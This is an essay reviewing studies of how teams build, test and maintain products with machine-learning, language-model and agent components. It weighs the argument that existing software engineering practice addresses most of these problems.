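For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, Holstein and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. Interviewees often learned of serious fairness problems from customer complaints or news reports. One engineer who worked on image classification said you find out "if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 36% said their team did not prioritize fairness at all, and 21% said their team prioritized it a lot or a great deal. Practice elsewhere could well be worse, because the researchers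 deliberately sought interviewees whose products had received bad press, and they warn that these people may be unusually motivated.

Waiting for complaints works only if the people affected can tell that something is wrong. Suppose the clinic's model overlooks likely absentees among patients new to the area because it has few records for them. These patients get fewer reminder calls and miss more appointments, but they don't know they might have been called, so they have no reason to complain.

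The same interviewees described their teams as proactive about security, which seems to conflict with the meta-summary. The likely explanation is that companies have long-established security checks for ordinary software but not for attacks on the model itself. Most of the interviewees' teams had no way to measure progress on fairness, which is consistent with the lack of standard assessment methods reported in the meta-summary. This makes the incentive problem harder to fix, because employees can't easily get credit for an improvement they can't measure, and without credit they have little working time to develop a measure.

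## The case for using existing software engineering knowledge, and the research proposed

Nahar and colleagues end the meta-summary with the opinion that teams can make a lot of progress through better education and wider use of good software engineering practice. They begin their argument by dividing the problems into old ones, old ones that machine learning makes worse, and new ones.

Long before machine learning, customers had unrealistic expectations, programmers were tempted to start coding before they understood the requirements, and people debated how to organize projects. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues think machine learning makes such problems worse because it raises hopes of amazing capabilities, makes schedules more uncertain and brings together people from more professions. They consider the problems with data and models new, along with several in architecture and testing.

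If many of the problems are old, software engineers have already spent decades on them, and teams can use the results without waiting for new research. Suppose a data scientist at the clinic's supplier miscalculates the number of days since each patient's last visit. Many programming teams have a colleague read every change before it goes into the product. If the supplier did the same, that colleague would have a fair chance of spotting the mistake. Nahar and colleagues still expect some problems to need new tools or practices, and think others may simply be hard.

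The counts support only part of this argument. For example, 12 papers report missing skills, but this doesn't show that a course would supply the skills or that better products would follow. Nahar and colleagues also acknowledge that their study doesn't support direct comparisons with ordinary software, so it can't show which problems machine learning makes worse. They found much more agreement on the problems than on how to overcome them, though this is partly because they extracted only challenges from the papers. They present their closing thoughts as reflection and say they cannot offer a rigorous analysis of solutions.

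### The research agenda

The authors make proposals for each area of development but don't say which ones require something new. The table roughly sorts the proposals. "Adopt" means using a known practice largely as it is, "adapt" means changing it to suit machine learning, and "invent" means finding a method that nobody has yet.

| Area | Proposal | Requires teams or researchers to |
|---|---|---|
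| Requirements | Teach customers and colleagues about machine learning before a project starts | Adopt |
| | Find ways to elicit and describe what a model must do | Invent |
| | Prepare for regulation and produce evidence of compliance | Adapt |
| Architecture | Develop design patterns for products with ML components | Adapt |
| | Teach ML practitioners to think about the whole system | Adopt |
| Models and data | Provide better infrastructure and tools | Adapt |
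| | Get the whole team to help with data | Adopt |
| | Agree on standards for code | Adopt |
| Testing | Find out why teams don't use the monitoring tools that exist | Adopt |
| Process | Evaluate ways of combining ML and non-ML work | Adapt |
| Teams | Improve education and collaboration | Adopt |

Most of these proposals adopt or adapt existing practices, which fits the paper's conclusion. One large exception requires inventing something new. It addresses vague goals and testing without a specification, and at least one of these problems appears in 26 of the 50 papers. A clinic manager who has learned that every model makes mistakes still needs a way to write down which mistakes matter for which patients. Nahar and colleagues say that the field does not yet seem to have a good solution.

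The evidence for teaching customers is weaker than the four citations suggest. Nahar and colleagues write that practitioners in several studies found training sessions useful, and they cite four papers. One is a 2014 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues on the meta-summary method, so the reference number is presumably a mistake. Another, a report by Sendak and colleagues on introducing a sepsis model into routine care, is not among the 50 papers in the review. The other two are the team's own 2022 interview study and Vogelsang and Borg's interviews with four data scientists.

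Compliance would need some adaptation. If a patient withdraws consent, the clinic's supplier can delete the record and log the deletion, as it would with any database. It is harder to show that the record no longer affects a model already trained on it.

Design patterns are reusable solutions to recurring design problems. For example, an app can run a small model on the phone and send only the uncertain cases to a larger model online. Nahar and colleagues think many of the architectural problems resemble those of other large distributed systems, so existing patterns should be a good starting point. They also think industry researchers are better placed to do this research, because academics rarely have access to such complex systems.

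Nahar and colleagues call code standards a possible "low hanging fruit" technically, but warn that many projects would have to change their culture to adopt them. Monitoring faces the same difficulty. Many practitioners already consider it important but put it off, and Naveed and colleagues' respondents complained of the extra work. A course on why monitoring matters would teach these people little. This seems to me the weakest part of the argument for education, since lack of time or reward can stop a team from using a practice it understands.

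Nahar, Kästner and colleagues find little research on processes for fitting ML and non-ML work together in production projects, and suggest evaluating which practices work in which settings. Advice on collaboration needs the same kind of evaluation.

### Products built mainly by software engineers

The same five researchers later examined code for *The Product Beyond the Model* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They searched GitHub, a website where programmers publish their work, for complete products with ML components. They started with 430,902 projects and used software to discard those without a user interface or any sign of machine learning. They then inspected about 4,000 by hand and found 262 products. The rest were mostly things like demos, research code and programming libraries.

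They studied 30 of the products in depth, spending 10 to 15 hours on each. The sample includes a plant-identification app, a video-conferencing program and software for making deepfakes. For each product, they identified the core contributors, who together had made 80% of the changes. Of the 92 core contributors (out of 140) whose backgrounds they could classify, 74 were software engineers and only ten were machine-learning specialists.

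If general engineering knowledge were what was missing, these products should be well engineered. Of the 30 products, 23 have tests for their ordinary code, but only eight have tests for their models, two check their data and one monitors its model in use. Of the 17 that train their own models, four have fully automated the training pipeline.

So the software engineers mostly applied what they knew to the ordinary code. Of the eight products with model tests, three test the model like ordinary code, checking that each prediction matches an expected answer, which is a poor fit for a model that is expected to be wrong sometimes. The findings narrow the case for existing knowledge but don't refute it. Established methods for testing and monitoring models exist, but a programmer can be good at the job without having learned them.

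The products also did badly at keeping parts separate, which is basic to ordinary software engineering. The researchers measured how often ML and non-ML code changed together and compared this with what would happen if changes fell on files at random:

relative coupling = observed coupling ÷ coupling expected by chance

In 12 of the 30 products, the two kinds of code often changed together. In one speech-recognition program, the script that trains the model also updates a button on the screen, so a developer who redesigns the button has to edit the training script. In the other 18 products, the two kinds of code changed together less often than chance would predict, but more often than the researchers would expect of fully separate parts.

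The divisions between professions that cause so much trouble in companies were hardly visible in these products. Contributors of both backgrounds worked on both kinds of code, and 13 products had only one core contributor. Model testing was still rare, so collaboration alone is evidently not enough to get models tested.

Some of these teams may have had little reason to do more. In 13 products, the model is an optional extra, such as recognition of facial expressions in a video call, and a mistake there does little harm. Thirteen products use only models that other people trained. Twenty-seven of the 30 products are not meant to earn money, which leaves little to spend on infrastructure. The researchers also suspect that open-source developers avoid monitoring because they don't want to collect data about their users.

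The sample was also limited to public work. The researchers found no training pipeline for four of the products that train their own models, though one may exist privately. They deliberately included popular and large products alongside randomly chosen ones, and advise against statistical generalization. They think the products are more like those of startups than those of big technology companies.

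### Evidence from a university course

*Beyond Models*, by Mashmool, Sawant and colleagues (2026), describes their attempt to teach the missing knowledge in a master's course at the University of Bremen. The course is modeled on one that Christian Kästner developed at Carnegie Mellon. Kästner has also published a textbook, *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), which other universities can build on.

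The 26 students worked in seven teams, each building a film recommendation system over a semester. They wrote requirements, compared designs and deployed their systems with monitoring. During the fourth assignment, the teachers warned them that the requirements would change but didn't say how. In the fifth, the teachers asked for changes such as adding a new dataset or combining several models.

Some teams had to rework their databases, models and screens, while others, who had built their systems from separate parts, needed to change very little. This is a small piece of direct evidence for the meta-summary's argument, because a standard design principle made an ML product easier to change. However, it comes from a handful of student teams, and the teams that used separate parts may have had more experience.

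Fourteen students answered a questionnaire about the course (the paper's conclusion says 16). In nine responses, students stressed that the quality of data and evaluation matters more than the choice of model, and nine responses showed greater appreciation of planning and requirements. Students still had trouble designing a system that could switch between models or fall back on a simpler one if the main model failed. Some teams still confused goals, requirements, specifications and assumptions. The course had no comparison group, and Mashmool and colleagues did not follow the students into jobs. The study therefore shows what students felt they had learned, but not whether the course leads to better products.

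### Had research on challenges reached saturation?

The meta-summary also claims that practices had settled and that research on challenges was approaching saturation, the point at which new studies stop finding new problems. The dates of the 50 papers give some support to the claim about saturation. Papers published by the end of 2020 cover 23 of the 24 themes, and the 24 papers from 2021 and 2022 add only one more, on testing and monitoring in production. But the themes are broad, so researchers can usually fit a new problem under an existing one.

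The search ended in 2022, before large language models became common in ordinary products. These models produce text in response to written instructions, called prompts. Developers usually rent them from another company instead of training their own. The clinic's supplier might use one to write the reminder messages.

Nadia Nahar and Kästner studied this change with researchers at Microsoft in *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024). They interviewed 26 of the company's managers, engineers and data scientists and emailed a survey to 12,878 people. They received 332 responses, of which 182 concerned language models. The response rate was under 3%, and few companies have Microsoft's resources, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

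Many of the problems found in the older studies recurred. Thirty percent of respondents reported the lack of a specification as a challenge, and one interviewee said the hardest thing had been answering "What is a bug?" Forty-seven percent said their teams chose quality measures ad hoc, and 77% reported laborious manual testing. Attention to the model also drew effort away from testing the whole product.

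The meta-summary had no separate theme for re-testing after a model is replaced, but 40% of respondents found it a problem. If the clinic's supplier moves to a newer language model, some messages may leave out the appointment date even though the prompt is the same, so somebody has to check them all again. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, which makes a failed test hard to interpret.

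The study's main purpose was to collect solutions, and it describes 19. Several are ordinary engineering practice. Every team interviewed released new features to a small group of users first, and 61% of survey respondents had used broader tests, such as tests of reliability. Other solutions adapt a known practice. For example, 43% of respondents had tried tests that accept a range of answers instead of a single correct one. A newer solution, which 51% had tried, is to have a second language model judge the output of the first. Some interviewees found these judges unreliable, and some teams used them even where an ordinary program could have checked the answer.

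Few respondents called any of the solutions useless, but the researchers did not test how well they work. One interviewee said existing habits can get in the way, because engineers used to ordinary tests wanted every test to pass, even though 63 failures might be an acceptable description of a model's limits. About a third of respondents had tried asking data scientists to help write the tests.

### Language-model products and agents since 2025

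Informal testing remains common. In 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, most of them without a dedicated evaluation system (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Many could collect test results but could not use them to improve their products, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the model or the part that looks up information, an old problem known as entanglement.

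The researchers regard informal "vibe checks", in which developers read some outputs and form an impression, as a necessary response to unpredictable models. They don't see them as bad practice. That is fair for qualities such as tone, which are hard to measure, but informal checks easily miss rare errors. If one in 100 of the clinic's messages gives the wrong date, the chance that 20 randomly chosen messages are all correct is:

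0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Someone who reads 20 messages would therefore miss the fault about four times out of five. Van der Maden and colleagues also want to help teams evaluate more systematically, so they disagree with the meta-summary less than they first appear to.

The best support for using existing engineering knowledge comes from research on agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps using other software. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews about 20 cases and survey responses on 86 systems in use or on trial. Reliability was the main difficulty, and teams dealt with it largely by limiting what an agent could do. For example, they let it read data but not change it, or gave it only its user's permissions. In 68% of the systems for which people answered the question, the agent took at most ten steps before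 a human intervened.

Pan and colleagues compare this preference for simple, controllable methods to traditional software engineering. They studied systems that had already reached users, so we can't tell from their results whether failed projects had neglected the same precautions. Evaluation was still weak, with 15 of the 20 cases lacking a standard set of test tasks with expected answers. Newer models could also break a working agent, so some teams kept old models running alongside the new ones.

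*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found the same trouble among people who build agents for programming. The researchers interviewed 20 practitioners between February and May 2026 and surveyed 80 more. Eighteen of the 20 lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's work was good. The researchers describe the effect of a supplier's model update as "change nothing, change everything", a play on Sculley and colleagues' phrase. Requirements, coordination and deployment still took a lot of work, and important knowledge still went unrecorded. For example, one participant could ask a colleague why some code was written a certain way, but the agent could not.

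Other parts of the catalogue matter less to these teams. Many rely on prompts instead of training a model, so they often don't need a pipeline for training data. The boundaries between researchers, engineers and product managers are also less distinct now, because one person with an agent can do work that used to require several specialists. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at big technology companies, and smaller firms may not have changed as much.

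Agents also make it harder to keep up the familiar engineering practice of having a colleague read every change. One participant told Lyu and colleagues that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines of code and now reach 10,000 or 20,000, and that people have started to give up reading them. Some teams have the agents maintain the code and rely on tests to catch mistakes, an approach that only 54% of survey respondents rated as effective.
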